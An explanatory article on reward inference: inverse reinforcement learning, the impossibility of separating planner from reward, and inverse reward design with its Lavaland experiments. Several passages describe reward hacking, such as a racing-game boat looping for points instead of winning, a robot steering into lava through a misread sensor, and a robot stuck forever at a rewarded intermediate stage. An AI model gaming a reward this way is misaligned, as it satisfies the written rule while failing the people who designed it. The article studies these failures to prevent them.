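# Inverse reward design and reward inference from tasks with known rewards

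## Why behaviour alone does not reveal a reward

Reward inference is a branch of machine learning that works out what a person wants from what they do or write. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and somebody has to supply the rule that determines the reward. Reward inference grew out of the difficulty of writing that rule. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey spanning economics and machine learning, gives chess as an easy case, with a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The rule is harder to write for a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. Inferring the rule from behaviour can work on a large scale. The survey's main example is Google Maps, where researchers fitted a reward model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved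 the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

Like behaviour, a reward rule that an engineer has written down is evidence of what the engineer wants, even if the rule is slightly wrong, and inverse reward design (IRD) uses it that way. To infer what people want from their actions or their written rules, a learner needs a model of how wants lead to each. One way to get that model is to watch people on tasks whose rewards are known, then apply it to tasks whose rewards are unknown. The model is necessary because behaviour alone, however much of it one observes, is compatible with every reward function.

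### Four squares in a row

A simple example world is a row of four squares, from left to right: a bakery, a doorstep, a stretch of pavement and a library. A person starts on the doorstep and makes two moves. Each move is a step left, a step right or a wait, and a step against the wall at either end leaves the person in place. The squares (states), the moves (actions), the rule for where each move leads and the limit of two moves make up the *world model*, written w, which is a task without its reward.

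A *reward function*, written r, gives each state or action a number for how good it is. In the grid, the person collects the number on the square they land on after each move. The "bread reward" puts 1 on the bakery and 0 on the other three squares. The "book reward" puts 1 on the bakery and 3 on the library.

A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. Suppose an observer watches the person, called the *demonstrator* in the literature, and finds that their policy is to walk left as far as the bakery and then wait there. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes where a policy comes from using a *planner* D, a function that takes a world model w and a reward function r and returns a policy, D(w, r). D includes all of the person's foresight, forgetfulness and bias.

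A person with an optimal planner looks both moves ahead. Under the bread reward, they go left and wait, for a total of 2. Under the book reward, they walk right twice, because 0 + 3 beats 1 + 1. A myopic person looks only one move ahead. Even under the book reward, they see 1 on the left and 0 on the right, so they go left to the bakery and then wait there, since the doorstep is worth nothing. The same two moves can therefore come from an optimal planner who doesn't value books or from a myopic person who does and would have done better in the library.

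### Inverse reinforcement learning and its usual assumptions

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the inference of a reward function from observed behaviour. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formally stated the problem for optimal behaviour in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Under that assumption, the learner keeps every reward function for which the observed policy collects the most reward possible. There is always more than one. If a reward function qualifies, so does the same function multiplied by ten. The reward function that is zero everywhere also qualifies, because all policies tie for best under it.

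People also slip, and a single slip contradicts strict optimality. A common softer assumption is *Boltzmann rationality*, on which better actions are exponentially more probable:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s plus the best total the person could collect afterwards. The *rationality coefficient*, β (beta), sets how strongly the person favours better options. On the doorstep with two moves left, under the bread reward, going left has a Q of 2, waiting has a Q of 1 (the bakery is still one step away) and going right has a Q of 0. With β at 1, the person goes left 67 per cent of the time, waits 24 per cent and goes right 9 per cent. With β at 3, the person goes left 95 per cent of the time, and with β at 0, all three moves are equally likely.

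Only the product of β and Q enters the formula. A person with twice the reward for bread and half the β behaves identically, so we cannot infer both the size of the reward and the degree of rationality from the same data. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025), which estimates the two together in competitive games, has to fix the size of the reward parameters in advance to recover both exactly. This ambiguity is mild because multiplying a reward function by a positive number does not change the order of preference.

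Economists derive a closely related formula from different assumptions. In their models, as Rawat and Rust explain, the person always chooses optimally, but the choice depends partly on passing tastes that the observer cannot see. So a step to the right that a roboticist would treat as a mistake is, to an economist, something the person wanted at that moment. Both interpretations can give the same choice probabilities, so even in the least extreme of the standard models, the modeller decides how to separate what someone wants from how well they pursue it.

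A Bayesian learner infers a probability distribution over reward functions instead of picking one. Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* combined prior knowledge with the demonstrator's actions to get this distribution. The probability of a reward function r given the behaviour is proportional to the prior probability of r times the probability of the behaviour under r, which depends on the planner. For example, a learner might give the bread and book rewards even odds and assume Boltzmann rationality with β at 1. A first step to the left has probability 0.67 under the bread reward and 0.24 under the book reward, so one such step raises the probability of the bread reward to 73 per cent. Waiting at the bakery afterwards adds no evidence, because it is equally likely under both rewards. After five mornings of the same behaviour, the probability of the bread reward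 is more than 99 per cent.

If the person is myopic and has the book reward, those five mornings have made the learner almost certain of something false, and a sixth will make it more certain. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman, among others, have tried to avoid such errors by building models of particular biases, such as myopia, by hand, but no list of biases is ever complete. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a full account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. They conclude that every usable model will be *misspecified*, meaning it will differ from the person's real planner.

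### The impossibility result

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour cannot determine both the planner and the reward without assumptions about the planner. This holds even if the learner is given the world model and the demonstrator's entire policy, including what the person would do in states they never reach, so further observation would not help.

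The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function r, there is a planner D′ such that D′(w, r) = π. To prove this, let D′ be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives, including r. Conversely, for any planner that can produce π, some reward function makes it do so. Behaviour therefore places no restriction on the reward and very little on the planner.

In the grid, three different people could follow the policy of walking left to the bakery and waiting there. The first maximises the bread reward and collects 2. The second *minimises* the negative of the bread reward, which is −1 at the bakery and 0 elsewhere, and gets the lowest achievable total, −2. The third follows the policy regardless of reward and may have the bread reward, the book reward or none.

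The three call for very different help. A machine that infers the bread reward will steer the person towards the bakery. One that infers the reverse and maximises it competently will keep the person away from the bakery, which is the worst it could do for someone who wants bread. Shah and colleagues observe that watching the same person on many tasks does not remove this danger, because someone who minimises −r acts exactly like someone who maximises r in every world model. The failure occurs in experiments as well as in theory.

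The myopic person with the book reward is an easier case, because more observation can distinguish them from a maximiser of the bread reward. If they start on the pavement instead of the doorstep, the library is one step away and they can see it, so they go right, whereas a maximiser of the bread reward would go left. The older literature on IRL mostly concerns ambiguities like this one, which more observation can resolve.

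That literature takes the planner as known. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard theorem for a demonstrator close to the Boltzmann kind: behaviour fixes the reward up to a "potential", an arbitrary number h(s) attached to each state. In the notation of Rawat and Rust, with the discount factor written γ, the rewards

r(s, a) + γ Σ h(s′) p(s′ | s, a) − h(s)

all produce the same policy, where p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. What the person gains in potential on entering a state, the person gives back on leaving it. The disguise holds only while actions keep their consequences. Once the transitions change, two rewards that had looked identical can recommend different behaviour, and for this reason observing the person in two sufficiently different environments can pin the reward down to a constant.

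If the planner is unknown, no number of environments is guaranteed to reveal the reward. Economists face a similar problem when they don't know a person's rewards, beliefs about the world or patience. Rawat and Rust calculate that with four states and three actions, a policy has 8 free parameters, while the rewards, beliefs and patience behind it have 57.

To measure how much a helper can lose by not knowing the reward, Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound from Tom Everitt and colleagues on *regret*, the reward the helper forgoes by following its own policy instead of the best one. Suppose r is the reward function with the largest gap, M, between the best and worst policies, so that M is the largest possible regret. If the helper's policy has regret x under r, it has regret M − x under −r, because the best and worst policies swap places. At least one of these is M/2 or more. Since behaviour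 rules out neither r nor −r, no policy can guarantee the helper a regret below M/2.

A Bayesian learner has the same problem. To compute how probable a policy is under a given reward, it must average over planners, weighting each by its prior probability, and the theorem places no constraint on those weights. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Hume's point that what ought to be cannot be derived from what is.

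A version of this problem arises in current AI training. Developers commonly fit reward models to human judgements about which of two responses is better, using the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Boltzmann formula for two options with the scale fixed. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) replaces this with a model in which the log-odds of a choice equal η + βΔ. Here Δ is the difference in reward the judge would find on full reflection, β is the judge's attention to that pair, and η is a default leaning, for instance towards whichever answer comes first. If judges prefer one answer 55 per cent of the time, the log-odds are about 0.2. With no default leaning, this could reflect a reward gap of 0.2 under full attention or a gap of 2 under a tenth of the attention. Xing proves that no estimator can separate reward, attention and defaults from comparisons alone, however many labels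 it has. This matters most for safety when a flaw is hard to notice, because a large reward gap can then look small.

### Preferring simple explanations

Impossibility theorems of this kind are common in machine learning, and the usual way around them is Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann spend most of their paper arguing that Occam's razor does not rule out a planner that contains a complete list of someone's actions, even though such a planner seems needlessly complex.

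They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a thing. Suppose the simplest planner and reward that fit the observed policy need K symbols together. Applying the planner to the reward yields the policy, so a program for the policy needs at most K symbols plus a short instruction. A few more symbols turn the policy into a planner that produces it whatever the reward, paired with a reward of zero. A few symbols also turn the policy into a reward function that gives 1 for each action the policy prescribes and 0 for any other, paired with a greedy planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward. In the grid, this would be a person who enjoys stepping left from the doorstep. These degenerate pairs are therefore at most a small constant longer than the simplest pair, provided the programming language can express such basic operations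 briefly. Likewise, if a planner and reward fit the policy, the reversed planner with the reversed reward fits it too, at nearly the same length.

The argument up to this point is proven. Armstrong and Mindermann then conjecture that the pair a sensible person would endorse is *not* close to the minimum, and they describe their case for this as mostly qualitative. A sensible pair has to specify human biases in detail, such as the fact that irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for goods, and how much stronger this effect is for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures disagree about which behaviour is rational, and the same person may change their mind under questioning. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer wants from behaviour without finding one.

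The best reply disputes this step. Human behaviour is complex too, so the complexity of the sensible pair matters only if something shorter generates the same behaviour. There may be nothing shorter, because the shortest program for a person's policy may work by running something like their planning on something like their wants. If so, every degenerate pair contains the sensible pair, since it has to contain the policy, and is slightly longer. A slight difference may be enough, because a standard simplicity prior halves the probability of a hypothesis for each additional bit, and ten bits make odds of about a thousand to one. The conjecture's reasoning also seems to apply too widely. One could similarly split the history of the universe into an empty beginning and a single law that lists every event, but this has not led physicists to abandon simplicity.

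The reply is good and leaves the conjecture open, but it does not resolve the ambiguity of sign. An instruction to minimise is as short as an instruction to maximise, and assigning the bakery a reward of −1 takes about as much code as assigning it 1. Program length therefore gives no reliable reason to prefer the hypothesis that a person wants bread to the hypothesis that they hate it and seek it out anyway. The comparison with physics is also weaker than it looks. Physicists mostly need their theory to predict, but a theory of human behaviour could predict perfectly without identifying what people want. Someone would still have to decide which parts of it a machine should serve and which it should correct.

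Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting a program's running time as well as its length does not exclude the planner that ignores its reward. With a small change to what planners take as input, it does not exclude the greedy planners either. Requiring planner and reward to be about equally complex excludes these planners but allows mixtures of them, such as a planner that ignores reward in half of all states and is greedy in the rest.

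Examining a person's reasoning as well as their behaviour might help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and he seems confident, though only one unlikely hand would beat hers. She calls. Either she wants the money and has worked out that Bob probably doesn't have that hand, or she wants Bob to win and believes from his confidence that he does. Her decision procedure would show which explanation is right, but only to someone who already knew what its internal symbols stood for.

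People still infer what others want from their behaviour every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this is possible because people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a reasonable attempt to get it. They call these *normative assumptions* and argue that a machine needs some of them built in, because it cannot learn them from observation.

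### Why the learner needs a model of mistakes

Predicting people very well does not remove the need for the split, as the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano explained in 2015. In what he called the easy goal inference problem, the learner has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. It has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Interviewing the person would add nothing, because the table already includes everything they would say if asked. Christiano thought the problem was still wide open.

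An accurate model of a person reproduces the person's errors, so a machine that acts on it gets "exactly to human mimicry and no farther". To do better, the machine needs an account of the person's mistakes to identify which parts of the behaviour to discard. Predictive accuracy cannot select this account, because all the rival accounts predict the same actions. In the grid, a robot that acts on a perfect model of the myopic person goes to the bakery every morning. It reaches the library only if its designers have represented the myopia as a mistake.

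Simple models of error can still be useful despite this argument. Boltzmann rationality is a crude theory of mistakes, but it can let a machine do somewhat better than the person it learns from. A person with the bread reward and β at 1 fails to go left a third of the time, a mistake that a machine that has inferred the bread reward never makes. Christiano accepts that simple error models work well enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another. He doubts that they work for designing a city or running a company, where nobody can say what a person free of error would do.

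Researchers can use known rewards to obtain the missing theory. Suppose an experimenter puts one coin on the bakery and three on the library, and the person cares only about coins. If the person still goes left to the bakery, they are not maximising. They are not minimising either, since a minimiser would avoid both squares. The experimenter then moves the bakery's coin to the pavement. A myopic person now steps right, while someone who ignores coins still walks left. Rawat and Rust describe a real case, involving professional tennis servers. The servers' reward can reasonably be treated as known, with 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. By fixing this reward and restricting the form the players' beliefs could take, the researchers could estimate how the players thought serve direction affected their chances.

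Tasks with known rewards can show an observer how a person plans, and this is sometimes a reason for caution. Once the observer knows that the person is myopic, the person's usual morning walk from home to the bakery gives no information about how much they value the library. What the observer learns also applies to new tasks only if the person plans the same way in them. Shah and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and call it strong, because people may have different habits for different kinds of task. For cases where no rewards are known, Shah and colleagues consider fitting the planner and rewards together, assuming that the person is close to optimal. Inverse reward design also needs an assumption, about designers rather than demonstrators.

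| Approach | Given | Assumed | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming the planner (standard IRL) | World model and behaviour | A particular planner, such as an optimal or Boltzmann-rational one | The reward function |
| Inverse reward design | A written (proxy) reward and the world model it was written for | Designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in that world | The intended (true) reward, as a probability distribution |
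| Learning from known-reward tasks | Behaviour on all tasks, and the rewards on some of them | The same planner on both sets of tasks | The planner, then the remaining rewards |
| Joint estimation | Behaviour on several tasks, with no rewards | The same planner throughout, and one close to optimal | Planner and rewards together |

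## Inverse reward design: a written reward as evidence of the intended one

Engineers mostly write reward functions by trial and error, adjusting them until the robot's behaviour looks right in a test setting. The resulting function may not work elsewhere. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly, keeping to dirt paths and off the grass where possible. She tests it on dirt and grass, but the robot later comes across lava. Alice never thought about lava, so her reward function gives it an arbitrary value, and the robot may drive straight in.

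An omission like Alice's can cause a *negative side effect*. A written reward can also lead to *reward hacking*, in which a machine collects the reward without doing the job. In one of the paper's examples, a boat in a racing game loops in place to collect points and never wins the race.

In IRD, Alice is the demonstrator, and her only action is to write a reward function, called the *proxy*. The robot infers the *true reward*, the one that expresses what she wants, from the proxy and the environment she wrote it for.

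### The reward design problem and its inverse

Satinder Singh and colleagues had already formalised Alice's side of the problem in 2010. A *reward design problem* consists of a true reward, a world model, a set of proxy rewards the designer could write, and a model of how the robot will behave under each proxy. The designer tries to pick the proxy whose resulting behaviour scores best under the true reward. Singh and colleagues studied robots with limited abilities, for which the best proxy may differ from the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead studied a limited designer, whose proxy differs from the true reward because she makes mistakes.

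In the inverse problem, the robot has to infer the true reward. It knows the proxy Alice wrote, the world model she wrote it for (the training environment), the other proxies she could have written, and how the robot would have behaved under each. The central assumption is that Alice is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to behaviour that earns more true reward in the training environment.

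To make this precise, the paper describes each route a robot can take by a list of features, such as how many squares of grass it crosses. A reward function is a list of weights θ, one per feature, and the reward for a route is the sum of each weight times its feature, written θ · f. Let f(r̃) be the average features of the routes that the robot takes in the training environment when it pursues the proxy r̃. The probability that Alice writes r̃ is then

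P(r̃ | θ, training environment) ∝ exp(β θ · f(r̃))

where θ holds the true weights. This is the Boltzmann formula again, applied to the choice of a reward function instead of a step. The coefficient β now sets how good Alice is at reward design. There is a second planner inside the first, because f(r̃) depends on how the robot plans. The paper assumes that the robot is also approximately optimal, taking routes with more proxy reward exponentially more often. That part of the model is comparatively safe, since engineers built the robot and can find out how it plans.

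Bayes' rule turns the formula round:

P(θ | r̃, training environment) ∝ P(θ) × exp(β θ · f(r̃)) / Z(θ)

Here P(θ) is the prior probability of the true weights, and Z(θ) is the sum of exp(β θ · f(q)) over every proxy q that Alice could have written.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people understand language. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. The robot likewise interprets Alice's proxy by considering what else she could have written.

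### An example with two routes

Suppose the training map has two routes to the target, a five-square route over dirt and a three-square shortcut over grass. Alice's proxy gives 10 for reaching the target, subtracts 1 for each square crossed and another 2 if the square is grass, and gives lava a weight of 0. The dirt route earns 5 and the shortcut earns 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the robot is exactly optimal, so it takes the dirt route.

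Suppose two candidates for the true reward match the proxy on everything except lava. The first subtracts 10 for each square of lava and the second adds 10. The dirt route crosses no lava, so its value is 5 under both candidates.

The probability of the proxy also depends on which other proxies Alice could have written. Suppose she had three options: the proxy she did write, the same one with a lava penalty of 10, and one that omits the grass penalty. The first two send the robot along the dirt, for a true reward of 5. The third sends it over the grass, for a true reward of 1. With β = 1, the probability that Alice writes the first is e⁵ / (e⁵ + e⁵ + e¹), or about 0.495, under both candidates, so if the robot started with even odds on the two lava weights, it still has even odds.

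The proxy does carry information about grass. Under a candidate with no grass penalty, the shortcut is worth 7, and the probability that Alice writes her proxy falls to e⁵ / (e⁵ + e⁵ + e⁷), or about 0.107. She is nearly 5 times as likely to write it under the candidates that penalise grass. The robot therefore ends up fairly sure about the terrain Alice tested, but remains completely unsure about any other terrain.

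By the same reasoning, if Alice had written the second proxy, with its explicit lava penalty, the robot would learn nothing more about lava, because the behaviour on the training map would have been the same. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this, and hold that rewards that lead to similar training behaviour should count as equally likely whichever one the designer wrote. But an engineer who penalises something absent from her tests probably means it. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, Dylan Hadfield-Menell said that a designer who notices such a gap would do best to add the missing terrain to the test environment. He also granted that designers choose test environments partly to communicate what matters to them, and that the model leaves this information out.

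Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result also applies to IRD. A designer who wanted the opposite of θ and reliably wrote the worst possible proxy for that goal would write exactly what Alice writes. IRD rules out this reading by assuming that designers try to get good behaviour and roughly succeed.

### The cost of considering every other proxy

In most applications of Bayes' rule, the normalising constant is the same for every hypothesis, so the learner can ignore it. But Z(θ) differs between candidate rewards and has to be included. One of the paper's NeurIPS 2017 reviewers was confused about why the constant ran over proxies instead of true rewards. The calculation uses both constants. The usual one makes the final probabilities of the true rewards add up to 1, while Z(θ) makes the probabilities of Alice's possible proxies add up to 1 under a single true reward.

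Leaving Z(θ) out would make the robot favour some candidates for no good reason. For example, a candidate that gives 15 instead of 10 for reaching the target adds 5 to every route on the training map, so it recommends the same behaviour. But exp(θ · f(r̃)) rises from e⁵ to e¹⁰, so without Z(θ) the robot would find this candidate 148 times as likely. With Z(θ), the extra 5 multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by e⁵, which cancels.

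The constant is hard to compute because, for each term, the robot must solve a whole planning problem to work out how it would behave under another proxy, and continuous weights allow infinitely many proxies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore offer two approximations.

One approximation replaces the full set of proxies with a random sample. The robot solves the planning problem once for each sampled proxy and reuses the solutions for every candidate reward. The team found that adding the candidate itself to the sample helped, as though Alice might have written down exactly what she wanted. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), suggests that this helps because the largest term dominates a sum of exponentials, and no proxy produces better behaviour under a given reward than that reward does.

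The other approximation sums over routes instead of proxies:

Z(θ) ≈ (sum over routes of exp(θ · f(route)))^β

This turns IRD into ordinary IRL from invented data. The robot works out how it would behave in the training environment under the proxy, treats that behaviour as if Alice had demonstrated it β times, and infers a reward from the demonstrations. The more it trusts her as a designer, the larger β is. In the example, one invented trip along the dirt gives odds of about 8 to 1 in favour of a grass penalty, compared with nearly 5 to 1 in the exact calculation. Three trips give odds of about 560 to 1. The odds on the two lava weights stay even for any number of trips, so trusting Alice more does not make the robot overconfident about lava.

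Under the approximation, a single proxy can also reveal little about the intended reward. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, describe a flight-booking program whose owner likes cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the program picks the right flight, a $7 nonstop, and never notices that she left out her dislike of overnight flights. IRD can infer from her reward that the nonstop flight was the best on offer, but not whether she would fly overnight to save money. The paper notes that a human would struggle to infer this too. In simulations with unseen sets of flights, plain IRD remained too uncertain to generalise well, so Mindermann and colleagues add follow-up questions for the designer.

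### Planning for the worst case

The robot's uncertainty about lava is useful only if it changes what the robot does. Suppose that on a new map, the robot can either go straight to the target over four squares, one of them lava, or take a detour over seven squares of dirt.

| Route | Reward if lava costs 10 | Reward if lava earns 10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, through lava | −4 | 16 | 6 | −4 |
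| Detour on dirt | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A robot that maximises expected reward goes through the lava. The two possible lava weights, 10 and −10, average to 0, which is the weight in Alice's proxy, so the robot does what it would have done if it had treated the proxy as the true reward. This happens because rewards are linear in the weights, so the expected reward of any route equals its reward under the average weights.

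Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot sample weights from its probability distribution and pick the route with the highest worst-case score across the samples. In the table, that route is the detour.

Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, objected that maximising expected reward is the standard definition of rational choice. Hadfield-Menell replied that the problem was the prior. A symmetric prior treats an unknown terrain as equally likely to be a disaster or a magic carpet that carries the robot to its goal, and the team used one partly out of laziness. If the robot thought lava might be worth −20 or 10, the straight route would average 1 and an ordinary maximiser would take the detour. Worst-case planning is a rough substitute for the belief that unfamiliar things do more harm than good, and it doesn't require the designer to specify how much more. But the designer still chooses how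 cautious the robot is by choosing the number of samples. The thesis notes that the worst of a set of samples approximates a low percentile of the distribution. That percentile is roughly the fifth with 20 samples and much lower with 1,000, which makes the robot much more cautious.

The robot can look for the worst case among the sampled rewards once for a whole route or separately at each step. The per-step method is more pessimistic, since it can take its penalty for lava from one sampled reward and its penalty for another strange terrain from a different one. It was also substantially more robust in the team's preliminary tests. Their explanation is that a modest sample may well include a bad weight for each strange terrain, but is less likely to include a single reward with bad weights for all of them.

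#### Why the worst case needs a reference point

Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that his first attempt at worst-case planning failed completely, and that he took a long time to find out why. The cause was a constant added to the reward, which is harmless during inference because Z(θ) cancels it. Suppose the sampled reward that penalises lava gives 110 for reaching the target instead of 10. The training map cannot rule this out, because the robot reaches the target on both routes. Under this reward the straight route now scores 96 and the detour 103, while the reward that favours lava still gives 16 and 3. The worst case is therefore 16 for the straight route and 3 for the detour. Both minimums come from the reward with the smaller constant, so the lava penalty in the other reward has no effect on the choice, and the robot drives into the lava.

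The remedy is to measure scores under each sampled reward function against a common reference before comparing them. One option is the reward that the training behaviour earns, which is 5 under the function that favours lava and 105 under the one that penalises it. After subtracting this, the straight route scores 11 and −9 respectively, and the detour scores −2 under both. The straight route's worst case is therefore −9 and the detour's is −2, so the robot takes the detour again.

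The choice of reference determines what the robot does when it is very unsure. If the starting square counts as zero under every reward, the robot tends to stay where it is. If the reference is the training behaviour, the robot tries to reproduce the mix of terrain it would have crossed in training. A third option compares each route with all the others available under the same reward. The training reference did best in the preliminary tests. The team attributed this to the similarity between the test and training maps, and expected the best choice to vary with the situation. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that a person has to supply the fallback, because the robot needs one precisely when it doesn't know what to do and so cannot work it out itself.

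### Lavaland

The paper tests these ideas in a grid world called Lavaland, where a robot moves in four directions over dirt, grass, lava and target squares. The training maps are 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test maps are 66.5 per cent dirt, 28.5 per cent grass and 5 per cent lava. The researchers compared robots that used IRD and worst-case planning with a robot that maximised the proxy literally, and measured the share of runs in which each entered lava.

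In the simplest version, the robot can recognise all four kinds of terrain, and the proxy's weight on lava is meaningless because the training maps contain no lava. This is a larger version of the two-route example. The IRD robots avoided the side effect.

The second version tests reward hacking. The robot has two sensors, each with its own indicators for dirt, grass and target. The sensors always agree in training, so the robot behaves the same there whether the proxy rewards "target" on one sensor, the other or both. On the test maps, one sensor reads lava as a target and the other reads it as grass. If the proxy relies on the first sensor, a robot that follows it literally heads for the lava when it is closer than the real target. The IRD robot assigns equal probability to Alice having meant the other sensor, which reads the same square as grass. A real target scores well under both interpretations,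 so worst-case planning leads the robot there. No part of the method is specific to hacking, and IRD's ability to handle both kinds of failure with one inference is a point in its favour.

Both versions assume that the robot has either an indicator for terrain nobody planned for or sensors that disagree about it. In the harder versions, the robot can't see the terrain type, only a random list of 50 numbers drawn from a distribution with its own averages and spread for each type. The intended proxy is 1 for target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one condition, the researchers drew 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains and fitted a linear rule that predicts these rewards from the numbers. The IRD robot still avoided lava, and its results were essentially the same as in the simpler versions. Many linear rules fit the familiar terrain equally well, and some penalise lava heavily.

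In the other condition, a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, and the proxy rewarded the labels. All the methods did much worse. The classifier has no label for lava, so on a map with several lava squares it is fairly likely to label at least one of them a target. IRD also did worse because the proxy's behaviour now depended on the labels, which are a non-linear function of the 50 numbers, while the candidate rewards were linear in those numbers. The robot had to find a linear rule that reproduced the behaviour and also work out how uncertain that rule was. This result is more worrying for practical use, since engineers routinely put a learned classifier between the sensors and the reward.

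The experiments show that the inference works when its assumptions hold, but they give no evidence that engineers behave as assumed. The researchers supplied the proxy rewards themselves, drawing them at random in the first two versions and setting them by hand in the others. A NeurIPS reviewer asked for a realistic task with a reward supplied by a human. The measure is also easy to satisfy, because a robot that never moved would score perfectly on avoiding lava.

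### Where the designer model breaks down

A robot that plans for the worst case avoids everything unfamiliar, good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold if it had not seen one in training. This does no harm in Lavaland, where the only unfamiliar thing is lava. In a setting full of unfamiliar but harmless things, the robot would keep taking detours or stand still.

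IRD can also fail in the opposite direction, by making the robot confident in a wrong reward. The robot considers only the reward functions in its hypothesis space, so it cannot infer a good approximation of the true reward if the space doesn't contain one. In the paper's example, a robot sees terrain as red, green and blue colour values. A linear function of those three values probably cannot express "dirt is fine, grass is worse and lava is fatal". The spread of the candidate rewards then no longer indicates what the robot doesn't know, and worst-case planning protects only against the candidates it includes.

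The third weakness is that Alice is modelled as a Boltzmann designer, whose mistakes are random. The more a mistake would reduce the true reward on the training map, the less likely she is to make it. But real designers make habitual mistakes. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) describes the habit of rewarding a step towards a goal as if it were a goal. Suppose a goal has a true reward of 20, the robot must pass through a stage with a true reward of −1 to reach it, and after each success the robot must wait a long time for another chance. A designer who likes to see progress gives the intermediate stage a proxy reward of 1. If the wait is long enough, a robot that maximises the average proxy reward per step stays at the intermediate stage forever, where its true reward is −1 at every step, the worst result available.

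If the designer tests this proxy, she sees the robot stuck and corrects the rule. If she doesn't, IRD makes matters worse, because the robot assumes that she chose the proxy for the behaviour it produces in that environment. It therefore takes being stuck as evidence that she wants it stuck, and a higher β makes it more certain. IRD guards against mistakes that the training environment hides, but not against those a designer would have seen there if she had looked properly.

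*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) reports a study in which 11 practitioners tried to pick the reward function that best matched another person's preferences. The study used Hungry-Thirsty, a small game in which Serena Booth and colleagues had found in 2023 that practitioners struggle with reward design. If trained people have trouble in a toy environment, a high β is hard to justify in a complicated one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues planned to study systematic errors and run experiments with human designers, and later work on learned models of the person addresses part of that plan.

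Filan also raised a worry about predictability. His text editor does exactly what he types, whereas a search engine guesses what he meant, and he would prefer a powerful machine to behave like the editor. Hadfield-Menell answered that in complex settings, a machine that follows instructions literally often behaves badly in predictable ways. The reference point restores some predictability because the designer can use it to choose in advance what the robot does when it is uncertain.

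### When the designer does not know the environment

IRD depends entirely on knowing which environment the designer had in mind. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyses a model without that knowledge. The designer first fixes a proxy, and a very capable agent then learns about its environment and maximises the proxy there. Given the true reward, the proxy is statistically independent of the environment, so someone who already knew what the designer wanted would learn nothing about the agent's environment from the proxy.

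Under this condition, the paper proves a lower bound on how much the proxy must convey about the true reward if the agent is to avoid catastrophe:

bits needed ≥ (1 / p) × KL(V, v)

V is the average true reward below which the result counts as a catastrophe, and v is slightly above what the agent would achieve by maximising an arbitrary reward function. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, here those of two coins that land heads with chances V and v. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, and p is the highest of these chances. If V is 0.5 and v is 0.01, the divergence is about 2.3 bits. If p is then one in a million, the proxy must convey at least 2.3 million bits.

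The factor 1/p arises because the designer cannot know which outcomes will be possible. Describing one safe outcome does not help if the agent cannot reach it, so the proxy has to cover a long list of alternatives. Alice's job is much easier because she has her map in front of her. She only needs the robot to prefer dirt to grass on that map, which takes a single bit, but her proxy guarantees nothing on any other map.

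The two assumptions concern different environments, so they conflict less than they seem to. IRD ties the proxy to the environment where Alice tested it, while the 2026 model assumes the proxy is independent of the environment where the agent acts. If the two environments are similar, the proxy carries information about the second and the independence condition fails. If they are not, the condition may hold, and then reading the proxy more carefully is not enough to escape the bound. The average of IRD's candidate rewards is still a fixed reward function built from what Alice wrote. So is the rule that scores each route by its worst candidate, provided the reference point comes from the training map. A fallback tied to the robot's actual surroundings, such as staying where it starts, would fall outside the theorem.

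The theorem also relies on the strong assumption that the true rewards of different outcomes are unrelated, so learning one gives no information about another. Marklund and colleagues relax this by letting outcomes fall into known clusters with the same reward, and argue that the number of bits may still be enormous. In Lavaland, by contrast, four weights determine the reward of every route on every map, so a designer who knew the right features could convey the weights in a few dozen bits. How well a proxy written for one place works in another therefore depends on how fully a manageable set of features can capture what people value, which neither paper measures.

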